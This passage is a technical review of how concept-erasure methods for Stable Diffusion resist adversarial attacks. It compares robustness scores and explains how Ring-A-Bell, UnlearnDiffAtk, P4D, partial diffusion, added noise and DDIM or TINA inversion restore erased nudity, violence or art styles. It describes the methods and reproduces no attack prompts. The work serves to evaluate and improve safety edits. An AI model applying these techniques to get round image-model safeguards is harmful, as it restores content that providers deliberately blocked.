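Two years later, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison in *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. They tested thirteen methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, including both variants of ESD, each trained on the same keywords for a given theme. They used Ring-A-Bell to make 150 prompts for nudity, 248 for violence and 103 for horror, and generated ten images from each. They then used a visual question-answering model to check whether each image showed the theme. The scores below are erasure proportions, the share of the unedited model's unsafe images that the method prevents, so higher means more robust. The third column gives the nudity score on ordinary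 I2P prompts.

| Method | Part it changes | Nudity, ordinary prompts | Nudity, attack | Violence, attack | Horror, attack | Overall, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strongest | None; steers sampling | 96.96% | 93.85% | 99.96% | 90.48% | 96.09% |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 72.11% | 92.05% | 99.69% | 83.57% | 93.96% |
| MACE | Cross-attention | 65.11% | 91.91% | 91.71% | 59.52% | 84.99% |
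| Safe Latent Diffusion, strong | None; steers sampling | 90.97% | 51.45% | 89.44% | 69.24% | 73.59% |
| SalUn | Selected denoiser weights | 80.93% | 73.72% | 54.19% | 33.97% | 55.89% |
| UCE | Cross-attention | 64.60% | 49.45% | 48.52% | 33.17% | 45.57% |
| Negative Prompt | None; steers sampling | 83.06% | 6.02% | 51.00% | 36.67% | 34.25% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, medium | None; steers sampling | 67.24% | 2.97% | 51.96% | 28.26% | 32.01% |
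| ESD-u | Denoiser except cross-attention | 64.00% | 44.33% | 14.92% | 17.03% | 24.35% |
| Ablating Concepts | Cross-attention | 46.75% | 4.01% | 39.01% | 10.12% | 22.23% |
| ESD-x | Cross-attention | 42.19% | 10.86% | 18.41% | 11.12% | 14.57% |
| SelfD | Linear layers added to the denoiser | 72.92% | 9.61% | 12.43% | 8.72% | 10.79% |
| SPM | Adapter on the denoiser | 7.91% | 1.31% | 7.07% | 9.32% | 5.79% |

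For nudity, ESD-u resisted the attack much better than ESD-x, with 44.33% against 10.86%. For violence, ESD-x did better, but by only 3.5 points. The same variant led on each theme with ordinary prompts, where ESD-x scored 39.77% on violence and ESD-u scored 17.87%. Relative to its score on ordinary prompts, ESD-x lost a larger share of its effect than ESD-u on both themes. That fits the ESD paper's argument that an edit to cross-attention depends more on how the prompt is worded, but it is not strong evidence because ESD-u had so little effect on violence to lose. Chen and colleagues also attribute the uneven results of fine-tuned erasers to hyperparameters that need adjusting for each concept, a problem they found especially pronounced in ESD-u.

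Results varied widely among the erasure methods that modify cross-attention. MACE, which trains cross-attention on images of the unwanted content, prevented 91.91% of nude images under attack, while Ablating Concepts prevented 4.01%. MACE also had the worst image quality and the worst match to prompts of the thirteen methods, so damage to the model may explain some of its score.

### When the eraser changes the text encoder

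AdvUnlearn had the highest overall score among the methods that change weights. A possible reason is that the attacker worked with the wrong encoder. Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TEA*, split a text-to-image model into a text encoder and an image generator $G$, which makes the argument easy to write down. For an adversarial prompt $\hat P$, the two kinds of eraser produce

$$\underbrace{G'\big(f(\hat P)\big)}_{\text{denoiser erased}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \underbrace{G\big(f'(\hat P)\big)}_{\text{text encoder erased}}$$

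where the prime marks the edited part. When the eraser changed only the denoiser, the encoder is still the one the attacker searched with. The prompt therefore delivers something close to $z$, and the attack succeeds if the edited denoiser still draws the concept from it. When the eraser changed the encoder, the denoiser would still draw the concept from $z$, but the prompt may no longer produce $z$.

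Ring-A-Bell's prompts could be particularly fragile in this respect, because the search chose their tokens only for mapping close to the target under $f$ in that exact sequence. A slightly altered encoder will probably preserve the ordinary meaning of a sentence, but a string of fragments may lose its effect. However, Hsu and colleagues note that the erased models they tested used different versions of the CLIP text encoder and still generated similar images from identical prompts, so a minor mismatch need not stop the attack.

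However, training an encoder to treat "nude" like a harmless word may not change its output for odd strings of word fragments. In that case, $f'(\hat P)$ is close to $f(\hat P)$ and the attack works as before.

Farashah and colleagues found that text-encoder erasers varied widely in their resistance to a set of Ring-A-Bell nudity prompts. The unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 had an ASR of 98.13%. Two text-encoder erasers, AdvUnlearn and DES, each had 0.93%. The team's own method, TEA, which trains the encoder until a second network can't distinguish prompts with the concept from matching harmless ones, had 0%. But Safe-CLIP, which also fine-tunes the text encoder, had 65.42%, much higher than two methods that change the denoiser, UCE at 21.50% and ESD at 26.17%. The paper's conclusion that text-encoder erasers are more robust therefore holds for three of the four it tested.

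Another explanation for AdvUnlearn's advantage, and the one Chen and colleagues prefer, is that Zhang and colleagues trained it against attacks. It was the only text-encoder eraser among the thirteen methods, so the table can't separate the effect of the component from the effect of the training. Attacks of this kind can also fail when the encoder is unchanged. MACE came within 0.14 points of AdvUnlearn on nudity, and the strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion beat it on every theme. Receler, which also leaves the encoder unchanged, had an ASR of 1.38% in *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026).

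AdvUnlearn also did better under attack than on ordinary nudity prompts (92.05% against 72.11%), and so did MACE. The wrong-encoder argument doesn't explain MACE's result, because MACE keeps the original encoder. The strength of the prompts is a more likely cause. Hsu and colleagues found that commercial services blocked nearly all their nudity prompts unless the explicit words were altered. Ordinary I2P prompts often lead to nudity through mild wording, which an eraser trained on explicit terms may miss. Ring-A-Bell adds the concept at full strength, so a well-generalised eraser may recognise its prompts easily.

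To tell these explanations apart, an attacker could search for tokens with the edited encoder but keep the target $z$ computed with the original, since the denoiser still responds to that target. If the resulting prompts restored the concept, searching with the wrong encoder would explain most of AdvUnlearn's resistance. Farashah and colleagues report that TEA also had the lowest ASR against white-box versions of Ring-A-Bell and two other attacks, but white-box access can mean several things, and they developed a text-encoder eraser themselves.

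Until such tests are common, a low Ring-A-Bell score is weak evidence of robustness, especially for an eraser that changed the text encoder. The *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (2024) uses Ring-A-Bell as its only test of robustness to attack. Its 1,000 prompts per concept are matched in a CLIP text encoder, which could favour erasers that change the encoder.

### Comparing scores between papers

Later papers using the same attack report very different attack success rates (ASRs), even for the unedited model. Hsu and colleagues measured 93.68% on nudity and Farashah and colleagues 98.13%. *UnHype* (2026) reports 90.52% on 95 prompts, and 0% for AdvUnlearn. In *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026), Stable Diffusion 1.4 averaged only 41.8% over three runs on 79 prompts, with a standard deviation of 3 points. An eraser with an ASR of 35%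 would be a large improvement over the first three baselines but a small one over the last.

The classifier accounts for part of the spread. Hsu and colleagues count only certain exposed body parts, and they compared this rule with the looser one from P4D, an attack that uses the erased model's weights. P4D's success rate against ESD was 21.05% under one rule and 66.31% under the other. According to the text, the stricter rule gave the lower rate, but the table's row labels imply the reverse. *VisualErase* (2026) reports that NudeNet often flags censored or non-explicit images as nudity, which would inflate attack success rates against erasers that cover people up or blur them.

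## UnlearnDiffAtk's prompts optimised against the erased model

In *To Generate or Not?*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023) introduced UnlearnDiffAtk, an attack for someone who has the erased model's weights. It runs the erased model to score each candidate prompt during the search, whereas Ring-A-Bell never runs that model. They tested UnlearnDiffAtk on ESD, Forget-Me-Not, Ablating Concepts, UCE and the strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion.

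UnlearnDiffAtk adds tokens before the original prompt, three for styles and objects and five for nudity and other unsafe content. A prompt for a wheat field in Van Gogh's style therefore still contains his name. The added tokens can change the context so that the erased model responds to the name again, or they can introduce the style themselves.

### From classifying images to searching for tokens

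The derivation starts from the fact that a diffusion model can also classify images. Add noise to a picture and let the model predict that noise several times, each time with a different prompt. The prompt that gives the smallest error is the model's best label for the picture. Write the error for a prompt $c$ as

$$L(c) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\,\big\|\,\epsilon-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,c)\,\big\|^2$$

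where $\theta^*$ stands for the weights of the erased model. The probability that the model generates the picture $x$ from prompt $c$ is roughly proportional to $e^{-L(c)}$. If every prompt is equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(c_i \mid x) = \frac{e^{-L(c_i)}}{\sum_j e^{-L(c_j)}} = \frac{1}{\sum_j e^{\,L(c_i)-L(c_j)}}$$

The attacker takes a target image that shows the erased concept and looks for the prompt $c'$ with the highest probability under this classifier. That means making the sum in the last denominator as small as possible. The sum is awkward, because it needs an error for every competing prompt and nothing determines which prompts should compete. Zhang and colleagues get rid of the competitors with an inequality:

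$$e^{\,L(c')-L(c_j)} \;\le\; \tfrac12 e^{\,2L(c')} + \tfrac12 e^{-2L(c_j)}$$

Only the first term on the right contains $c'$, so the attacker can lower the bound by lowering $L(c')$ and ignore the rest. The paper's appendix shows that with a single competitor the bound is unnecessary. The same is true for any fixed list of competitors. The term for $c'$ itself equals one, and every other term is $e^{L(c')}$ multiplied by a number that doesn't depend on $c'$, so the sum falls exactly when $L(c')$ falls. Either way, the search becomes

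$$\min_{c'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\,\big\|\,\epsilon-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_{\text{tgt},t},c')\,\big\|^2$$

UnlearnDiffAtk uses the same loss as concept inversion, and both keep the model's weights fixed. Concept inversion can move a vector anywhere in the embedding space, but UnlearnDiffAtk must end with real tokens, so it maps the updated vectors back to the vocabulary after each gradient step.

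Without the competing terms, the loss favours any tokens that make the target image easier to denoise, including tokens that capture its colours or layout. A low loss alone doesn't show that the concept has returned, so the team generated a new image from each adversarial prompt and ran a separate classifier on it. They used NudeNet to detect nudity, Q16 for other unsafe content, a ResNet-50 for objects, and a network fine-tuned on 129 painting styles to recognise Van Gogh's style.

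### How P4D uses the original model

A second attack appeared at almost the same time. Chin, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Prompting4Debugging*, abbreviated to P4D, let the unedited model draw an unsafe image from a prompt $P$ and added noise to it. They then searched for a new prompt $P^*$ that makes the erased model predict what the original model predicts:

$$\min_{P^*} \; \big\|\,\epsilon_{\theta}(z_t,P)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,P^*)\,\big\|^2$$

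Here $\epsilon_\theta$ is the original denoiser and $z_t$ is the noisy latent. UnlearnDiffAtk replaces the first term with the noise that the attacker added, so it needs a picture of the concept but no second network during the search. It took about a quarter less time per prompt. The original model generated the target pictures in the main experiments, but pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1 worked about as well. With these pictures, the attack success rate (ASR) against ESD went from 76.05% to 73.94% on nudity and from 32% to 34% on Van Gogh, and it stayed at 60% on churches.

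Dropping the original model barely lowered the attack's success rate. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, UnlearnDiffAtk had a higher success rate than P4D against ESD, both on nudity (76.05% versus 69.71%) and on all four objects (by four to eight points). P4D did slightly better in several other cases, such as against Forget-Me-Not on violence.

Chin and colleagues scored their attack more strictly, keeping only prompts that gave an unsafe image on the unedited model and a safe one on the protected model, so that every success came from the attack. They generated three images per prompt and counted a success if any of them was unsafe. On the 361 nudity prompts that qualified for ESD, a version with 16 new tokens succeeded on 50.65%, and a version that inserts tokens into the original prompt succeeded on 47.19%. At least one of the two worked on 66.58%.

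P4D also supports the idea from the concept inversion experiments that an erased model blocks a region of inputs. Among the 16-token prompts that worked on ESD, 81.12% also produced nudity in the unedited model, and more than 94% worked on the two strongest settings of Safe Latent Diffusion. But only 17.78% of the prompts found by attacking its strongest setting worked on ESD. An attacker who searches against ESD has to find inputs outside its blocked region, and those inputs usually work on the other models too.

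Methods that steer sampling can look safer than they are, because the steering also interferes with the search for adversarial prompts. When Chin and colleagues turned steering off during the search and back on for the test, the success rate of their 16-token attack against the strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion rose from 25.67% to 40.98%.

### The ranking depends on how the attack is scored

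Zhang and colleagues define the ASR as the share of prompts that succeed without any attack plus the share that succeed only with it. An eraser that blocked few prompts before the attack therefore gets a high ASR even if the added tokens do little. The first two number columns below come from the paper. The gain is the difference between them in percentage points, and the last column divides the gain by the share of prompts that the eraser had blocked before the attack.

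| Concept | Eraser | ASR, no attack | ASR, attack | Gain | Blocked prompts that the attack reopened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh style, top-1 | ESD | 2% | 32% | 30 | 31% |
| | Forget-Me-Not | 10% | 56% | 46 | 51% |
| | Ablating Concepts | 12% | 77% | 65 | 74% |
| | UCE | 62% | 94% | 32 | 84% |
| Church | ESD | 14% | 60% | 46 | 53% |
| | Forget-Me-Not | 52% | 96% | 44 | 92% |
| Parachute | ESD | 4% | 54% | 50 | 52% |
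| | Forget-Me-Not | 46% | 100% | 54 | 100% |
| Tench (a fish) | ESD | 2% | 36% | 34 | 35% |
| | Forget-Me-Not | 42% | 100% | 58 | 100% |
| Garbage truck | ESD | 2% | 24% | 22 | 22% |
| | Forget-Me-Not | 40% | 98% | 58 | 97% |
| Nudity | ESD | 20.42% | 76.05% | 55.6 | 70% |
| | Forget-Me-Not | 88.03% | 97.89% | 9.9 | 82% |
| | Safe Latent Diffusion, strongest | 33.10% | 82.39% | 49.3 | 74% |

On Van Gogh's style, ESD is the most robust by ASR under attack, followed by Forget-Me-Not, Ablating Concepts and UCE. Ranked by how much the attack raises ASR, UCE moves from last to second, two points behind ESD, a difference of one prompt out of 50. UCE's ASR under attack is 62 points higher than ESD's, but it was already 60 points higher without the attack.

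The gain is also flawed, because it makes a failed eraser look robust. The attack gained only 9.9 points against Forget-Me-Not on nudity because 88% of the prompts already worked without it. The last column corrects for this and restores the original order on Van Gogh, but it relies on small groups of prompts. UCE had blocked 19 prompts before the attack, and Forget-Me-Not had blocked 17 of the 142 nudity prompts. On Van Gogh, Ablating Concepts was much easier to break than ESD by all three measures. For UCE, the table shows at most that the edit was weak before the attack.

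The style classifier's threshold also affects ASR. "Top-1" counts an image only if Van Gogh is the classifier's first guess, which Zhang and colleagues found too strict in places. If Van Gogh may be among the first three guesses, ASR rises from 16% to 76% for ESD and from 78% to 100% for UCE. ESD's 60-point gain is the largest of the four erasers, but its ASR is still the lowest. The table's 77% for Ablating Concepts is an error, since 50 prompts cannot produce that percentage. The true score was probably 76% or 78%, which would leave its place unchanged.

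The paper's claim that ESD is more robust than Forget-Me-Not and Safe Latent Diffusion on unsafe content holds only for nudity. On 756 violence prompts, the attack success rate was 80.82% for ESD and 62.57% for Safe Latent Diffusion. On 727 prompts about illegal activity, it was between 82% and 87% for all three.

### Random tokens also break ESD

In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues compare the optimised tokens with random ones on ESD's nudity model, giving random text 40 tries per prompt to match the 40 optimisation steps. Of the 142 prompts, 29 worked with no attack, 82 (57.75%) with random tokens and 108 with optimised ones. Random tokens therefore account for 53 of the 79 additional prompts that worked under UnlearnDiffAtk, or two thirds.

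ESD's suppression of nudity often fails when unrelated tokens come before the prompt, so the 76.05% doesn't depend on finding a rare combination of tokens. Chin and colleagues saw a weaker version of this effect. Random tokens inserted into the original prompts, with three images each, succeeded on 14.13% of prompts that ESD had blocked, while 16 random tokens alone succeeded on 0.95%. The original words seem to supply most of the concept, and the extra tokens seem to interfere with ESD's suppression of it.

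The effect of token position fits this explanation. The attack succeeded 76.05% of the time with the tokens before the prompt and 66.90% with them after it. In CLIP's text encoder, each token's output depends only on that token and the ones before it, so a prefix changes the vectors of all the words that follow, while a suffix leaves them unchanged. A suffix still works fairly often, so the added tokens must also contribute through their own vectors.

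The result ranged from 71.13% to 76.05% depending on prompt length, with the paper's default length scoring highest. *On the Vulnerability of Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that its search, RECORD, succeeds significantly more often than earlier attacks, so the 2023 scores are better read as lower bounds on how often the concept can return.

### Which version of ESD the team attacked

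The UnlearnDiffAtk paper does not specify which ESD variant it attacks, in either the main text or the appendix. The appendix mentions only that ESD builds on the CompVis version of Stable Diffusion, which is true of both ESD-x and ESD-u. Gandikota and colleagues released their weights with "ESDu1" in the file name for nudity and "ESDx1" for Van Gogh and five other art styles. If the UnlearnDiffAtk experiments used these files, the attacks targeted ESD-u for nudity and ESD-x for Van Gogh.

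The scores without an attack support the same conclusion for nudity. ESD's 20.42% is close to the roughly 17% of images with exposed body parts that remained after ESD-u with $\eta=1$ in the original ESD paper. ESD-x left much more on ordinary prompts in the comparison by Chen and colleagues described earlier, where 58% of unsafe images remained after ESD-x and 36% after ESD-u. The test sets differ, so these results don't prove the conclusion.

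It is harder to tell which component was edited in the object models. According to Chin and colleagues, the released object models covered only cars and French horns, so Zhang and colleagues presumably trained their own for churches, parachutes, tench and garbage trucks. The ESD paper recommends ESD-u for classes of objects. The documentation of eval-learn, a software package for training and testing erasers, instead recommends the cross-attention setting for "specific objects" and the setting that leaves cross-attention unchanged for nudity and violence. The package also has settings that train only self-attention or the whole U-Net, so the label "ESD" on a later result can mean any of four edits.

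The Hugging Face user telcom, a third party, states in *esd_NSFW* that the nudity model in the later *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* is the official ESD-u file, so I don't have to infer the variant there. Ring-A-Bell's prompts barely affected ESD in that benchmark, with nudity in 22.2% of images from ordinary prompts and 21.7% under attack, while the unedited model's rate rose from 51.5% to 62.3%. If Zhang and colleagues used the same file, prompts written without access to the model had little effect on it, but prompts optimised against it succeeded on three quarters of the test.

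Much later work uses ESD's nudity score under UnlearnDiffAtk as a baseline, so it matters which variant was attacked. If the figure describes ESD-u, which is more likely, then a method that edits every part of the denoiser except cross-attention failed on 76% of the prompts. The figure would then not measure how well erasers that edit only cross-attention resist the attack on nudity. If it describes ESD-x, the baseline is a variant that its developers did not recommend for nudity. A newer eraser that changes the whole denoiser or the text encoder could then beat the baseline partly because it edits more suitable layers, and ESD-u's resistance to this attack would remain unmeasured.

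Scores reused from another paper also depend on that paper's test conditions. In the 2024 AdvUnlearn paper, Zhang and colleagues report ESD's nudity score under UnlearnDiffAtk as 73.24%, which is 104 of 142 prompts instead of 108. They also compare robustness, measured by UnlearnDiffAtk scores, with image quality, measured by FID. By August 2026, *TINA+* gave 23.24% for UnlearnDiffAtk against AdvUnlearn, which matches 33 of 142 prompts. The success rates it gives for its own attack are all consistent with a set of 118 prompts, so the two attacks' results probably come from different tests.

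*TRCE* (2025) tests its eraser on the 151 adversarial P4D prompts that Chin and colleagues released. Those prompts came from a search against older models, so the test measures whether old attacks transfer to a new eraser. A low score is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than a low score from a new search against the eraser itself.

### What the style results say about cross-attention

The Van Gogh test may contain no whole-denoiser eraser, so its results may not show that cross-attention-only erasers break more easily. UCE and Ablating Concepts have the highest scores, and both normally edit the cross-attention keys and values. ESD has the lowest score, but it is also a cross-attention-only eraser here if the team used the released ESD model for Van Gogh. Forget-Me-Not can train either the cross-attention layers or the whole U-Net, and the attack paper doesn't report which was trained.

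In that case, ASRs range from 32% to 94% among edits to the same kind of layer, so something other than the layer type must cause the difference. The four methods differ in their losses, in strength, and in how much of the style they had removed before the attack. Even if ESD turned out to be ESD-u, the methods compared would differ in both layers and loss.

The nudity results can't fill the gap, because Zhang and colleagues left out UCE after failing to reproduce its published erasure of unsafe concepts, and Forget-Me-Not had failed on 88% of prompts before the attack. UCE also failed to erase nudity in the *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, where nudity appeared in 51.4% of UCE's images and 51.5% of the unedited model's. The version that Chen and colleagues tested did prevent about 65% of nude images on ordinary prompts, so the result seems to depend on how each team set up the edit.

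UCE's weakness on Van Gogh doesn't extend to every concept. *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models* (2026) measured how often each concept still appeared after erasure, without an attack. Van Gogh's style remained in 24.2% of UCE's images and 2.9% of ESD's, compared with 67.9% for the unedited model. Mickey Mouse remained in 1.1% of UCE's images and 1.3% of ESD's, and Pikachu in 0.8% and 1.7%. UCE edits the same matrices in each case, so the choice of layers alone can't explain its poor result on Van Gogh.

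## Recovering an erased concept without a text prompt

Concept inversion, Ring-A-Bell and UnlearnDiffAtk all act through the text encoder and cross-attention. When such an attack fails, either the denoiser can no longer generate the concept or the attack's signal didn't reach the layers that still can. Several groups have tried to distinguish these cases by putting information into the noisy latent instead of the prompt.

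Under the component hypothesis, a text-encoder eraser should resist adversarial prompts but fail when an attacker manipulates the latent, which never passes through the text encoder. An eraser that changes only cross-attention should also do badly against latent attacks, while ESD-u and other erasers that train the rest of the denoiser have a better chance of resisting them.

"Text-free" usually means an empty prompt, which slightly weakens this prediction. The text encoder still turns an empty prompt into vectors that affect the image through cross-attention, so editing either component can have some effect. Classifier-free guidance has no effect, however, because the two noise predictions it compares are identical.

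### Finishing an image that the original model began

In partial diffusion, the erased model finishes an image that the original model began. Sharma and colleagues vary the original model's share of the steps, which they call $\psi$. Both models receive a prompt that names the erased concept, so the probe is not fully text-free. The concept returns only if the edit fails to steer the partly formed image away from it.

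With $\psi = 0.25$, an ESD-x model again produced *The Starry Night* in Van Gogh's style. A model from which Ablating Concepts had removed illustrator Greg Rutkowski's style again generated dragons in that style. An SDD model with nudity erased did not generate it again. All three methods normally edit cross-attention, so the choice of layers can't explain the difference. The erased concepts also differ, and each example is a single series of images.

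Sharma and colleagues also propose two scores that measure recovery as $\psi$ grows. The Concept Retrieval Score compares the latent representations of the erased and original models. The Concept Confidence Score is the probability that the erased model's images show the original concept. FID and CLIP scores depend only on finished images, so they can miss a concept that returns when generation starts from an intermediate step.

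### Steering away from a concept or destroying it

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) combines this probe with others to test two accounts of erasure. Under "guidance-based avoidance", the model can still draw the concept, but the edit redirects the prompt's guidance towards something else. Under "destruction-based removal", the guidance still points to the concept, but the edit has made images of it so unlikely that the model generates something similar instead. Other inputs should therefore recover the concept after avoidance but not after removal, although removal may also damage related concepts.

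The team erased ten objects and three styles (Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol) from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with seven methods. UCE, ESD-x and RECE edit only cross-attention. RECE repeatedly finds embeddings that still produce the concept and removes them with a closed-form edit. ESD-u and the task vector change more of the U-Net. Gradient ascent reverses the sign of the ordinary training loss on images of the concept. STEREO searches for adversarial prompts and then fine-tunes the model against them.

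The paper describes 100 prompts spanning the 13 concepts, each with its own random seed. This probably means 100 per concept, since the team cut the slower UnlearnDiffAtk to 30 prompts per concept. The table gives the percentage of images in which a classifier ranked the erased object first. The last column gives the same measure for concepts that the eraser should have preserved.

| Eraser | Ordinary prompt | Textual Inversion | UnlearnDiffAtk | Added noise | Completion after 5 of 50 steps | Completion after 10 of 50 steps | In-painting | Unrelated concepts |
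|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | – | – | – | – | 78.0 | 78.0 | 77.7 | – |
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 21.9 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 69.1 | 75.0 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 13.0 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 68.2 | 71.7 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 21.0 | 30.7 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 69.1 | 71.3 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 16.6 | 27.7 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 68.5 | 70.4 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 11.0 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 66.8 | 60.4 |
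| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 63.8 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 61.7 | 52.2 |

Lu and colleagues conclude that UCE, ESD-x and ESD-u steer the model away from the concept, while gradient ascent comes closest to destroying it. They treat the task vector and STEREO as mixed cases. The RECE results show why the extra probes are useful. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on only 7.2% of images, but the erased model completed 36.5% of the images that the original model had processed for just five steps. STEREO resisted completion after five steps but not after ten.

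In-painting is a weaker test. The team covered a square in the middle of a picture of the concept, about 19% of the image, and had the erased model fill it in. The classifier judged the whole picture, so it could often recognise the object from the uncovered part. Even gradient ascent scored 61.7%.

The CLIP similarity between the filled square and the concept's name is more informative because it excludes the rest of the image. It was 29.5 for the unedited model, 26.9 for UCE, 26.8 for ESD-x, 25.9 for the task vector, 24.8 for gradient ascent, 23.9 for ESD-u and 22.7 for STEREO. ESD-u did better than gradient ascent, although ESD-u is one of the methods that only steer away from the concept. Most of these differences are small relative to the standard deviations of two to three points. The task vector model, which had withstood Textual Inversion, still filled in recognisable parts of *The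 Starry Night*.

### Adding noise during sampling

The noise probe keeps the ordinary prompt and changes only how the erased model samples. After each denoising step, it adds extra random noise:

$$\tilde x_{t-1} = (\tilde x_t - \alpha\,\epsilon_D) + \eta\,\epsilon$$

Here $\alpha\,\epsilon_D$ is what the denoiser removes, $\epsilon$ is fresh Gaussian noise and $\eta$ sets its strength. If the edit only diverts the path from noise to image, the added noise may move the latent back to a region where the model still generates the concept. For each prompt, Lu and colleagues generated 24 images with different noise settings and kept the one with the highest CLIP similarity to the concept's name.

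Much of the effect came simply from using a random sampler. The erased models rarely drew the concept with the default deterministic sampler (see the ordinary-prompt column). Switching to DDPM, a standard sampler that adds moderate noise at each step, raised the rate to 13.0% for ESD-u, 16.9% for UCE and 20.4% for ESD-x. This switch accounts for 45% to 71% of the increase under the full probe, and any user can make it without mounting an attack. Picking the best of 24 images may explain part of the rest.

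In some cases the probe recovered a concept that optimised attacks had not. It recovered the church concept from models on which both Textual Inversion and UnlearnDiffAtk had failed, including models edited with gradient ascent and STEREO.

Lu and colleagues also sketch a proof that adding noise gives the erased concept a nonzero probability of returning. The proof assumes that the erased model retains a weak trace of the concept, which the probe is meant to establish. A nonzero probability also proves little, because Gaussian noise can in principle produce any image.

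### How the image changes as erasure gets stronger

The two accounts also imply different replacements for the erased concept. Lu and colleagues strengthened each edit and measured how far the CLIP embeddings of the images moved from the original concept. With gradient ascent and the task vector, the distance grew roughly in line with the strength, and the models often produced one consistent alternative. With ESD-x and ESD-u, the images soon resembled those from an empty prompt, varied more, and changed little as the edit got stronger.

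ESD's training target is enough to explain its varied images. The loss starts from the model's prediction for an empty prompt, so successful training should produce variety whether or not the model can still draw the concept. Similarly, an eraser that maps Van Gogh to a fixed substitute could produce a consistent replacement without destroying the model's ability to draw his style. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that steering the model away from a concept can also yield consistent alternatives.

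### ESD-x beside ESD-u

Lu and colleagues trained both variants for 200 steps at the same learning rate, so they provide a much better comparison of components than the concept inversion experiments. The variants differ by 2.6 points on ordinary prompts and 0.9 points on unrelated concepts.

ESD-u resisted every probe better. The gap was 34.1 points for Textual Inversion and 17.9 for completion after ten steps, but only 5.3 for completion after five steps, 4.4 for UnlearnDiffAtk, 3.0 for added noise and 0.6 for in-painting. Most of these scores have standard deviations of around three points, so only the two largest gaps are clear.

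The completion results fit the component hypothesis. When the original model ran ten steps instead of five, ESD-x's rate rose by 17.0 points and ESD-u's by 4.4. An unfinished image passes through layers that ESD-u changed and ESD-x did not. The gap for Textual Inversion also fits, because its signal enters through the prompt but still has to pass through the layers that ESD-u trains.

However, ESD-u's advantage depends on the set-up. In the earlier concept inversion experiments, learned embeddings recovered about as much from ESD-u as from UCE, whereas here the rates are 31.8% for ESD-u and 71.2% for UCE. Lu and colleagues used a fifth as many training steps as the original ESD paper. They say that ESD-u trains the U-Net's weights, but not whether they left out cross-attention.

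Editing more of the U-Net isn't enough to prevent recovery either. After five steps, ESD-u completed 32.5% of images as the erased concept, compared with 2.4% for the task vector.

### Turning a picture back into noise

Another group of probes starts from a finished picture. DDIM is a way of sampling in which the starting noise and the prompt fully determine the image. DDIM inversion runs the process backwards to find noise that leads to a given picture, and image editors use it to modify photographs. The exact relation between two neighbouring latents is

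$$z_t = C_1(t)\,z_{t-1} + C_2(t)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ come from the noise schedule. Because $z_t$ appears on both sides, standard inversion approximates the noise prediction with the one from the previous latent.

Weng and colleagues used the unedited model to generate images of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, inverted those images into noise, and generated new images from that noise with the erased models. They inverted with the erased model itself in the white-box setting and with the unedited model in the black-box setting. The table, from their supplementary results, gives the percentage of new images that still contained the erased object. With ordinary prompts, 96.1% of the unedited model's images contained the object.

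| Eraser | Ordinary prompt, no inversion | White-box, empty prompt | White-box, object named | Black-box, empty prompt | Black-box, object named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD (variant not named) | 26.5 | 92.9 | 57.5 | 57.3 | 39.5 |
| UCE | 18.5 | 94.9 | 91.2 | 95.2 | 34.7 |
| Receler | 15.0 | 94.4 | 59.7 | 79.0 | 28.0 |

UCE scored almost the same with an empty prompt whichever model did the inversion. This fits UCE's edit formula, which should keep the edited model close to the original when the prompt doesn't name the concept. ESD's score fell from 92.9% to 57.3%, so its training must also have changed how the denoiser behaves with an empty prompt.

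Naming the object helped ESD and Receler in the white-box setting but hardly affected UCE. This is likely because UCE makes the name act like a neutral prompt, whereas ESD trains the model to move away from the concept when the name appears in the prompt.

Weng and colleagues also inverted the pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and generated images with erased versions of 1.4. They write that this mismatch consistently gave higher rates than the black-box setting with matching models. The rate did rise for ESD, to 89.9%, and for Receler, to 90.5%, but for UCE it fell from 95.2% to 78.1%.

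### TINA and the control with an untrained network

With an empty prompt, the small errors in standard inversion build up over the steps. The conference version of *TINA+*, published in March 2026, introduced an attack called TINA that corrects them. At each step, TINA searches for the latent that satisfies the exact relation:

$$\min_{z_t}\;\big\|\,C_1(t)\,z_{t-1} + C_2(t)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing) - z_t\,\big\|^2$$

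TINA uses only the erased model, an empty prompt and a picture of the concept to search for noise from which the same model then generates an image. On an ESD model with the tench erased, the attack success rate (ASR) was 30% for standard inversion with a text prompt and 70% for TINA. Against eight methods that erase Van Gogh's style, TINA's ASR ranged from 44% for STEREO to 80% for SPM.

Five months later, *TINA+* reported a control that undermines these results. The team ran TINA on an untrained U-Net with random weights. A classifier still found Van Gogh's style in 60% of the images, and a celebrity detector recognised Taylor Swift in 88%. An ASR of 70% for an erased model is therefore little evidence that the model retains Van Gogh's style.

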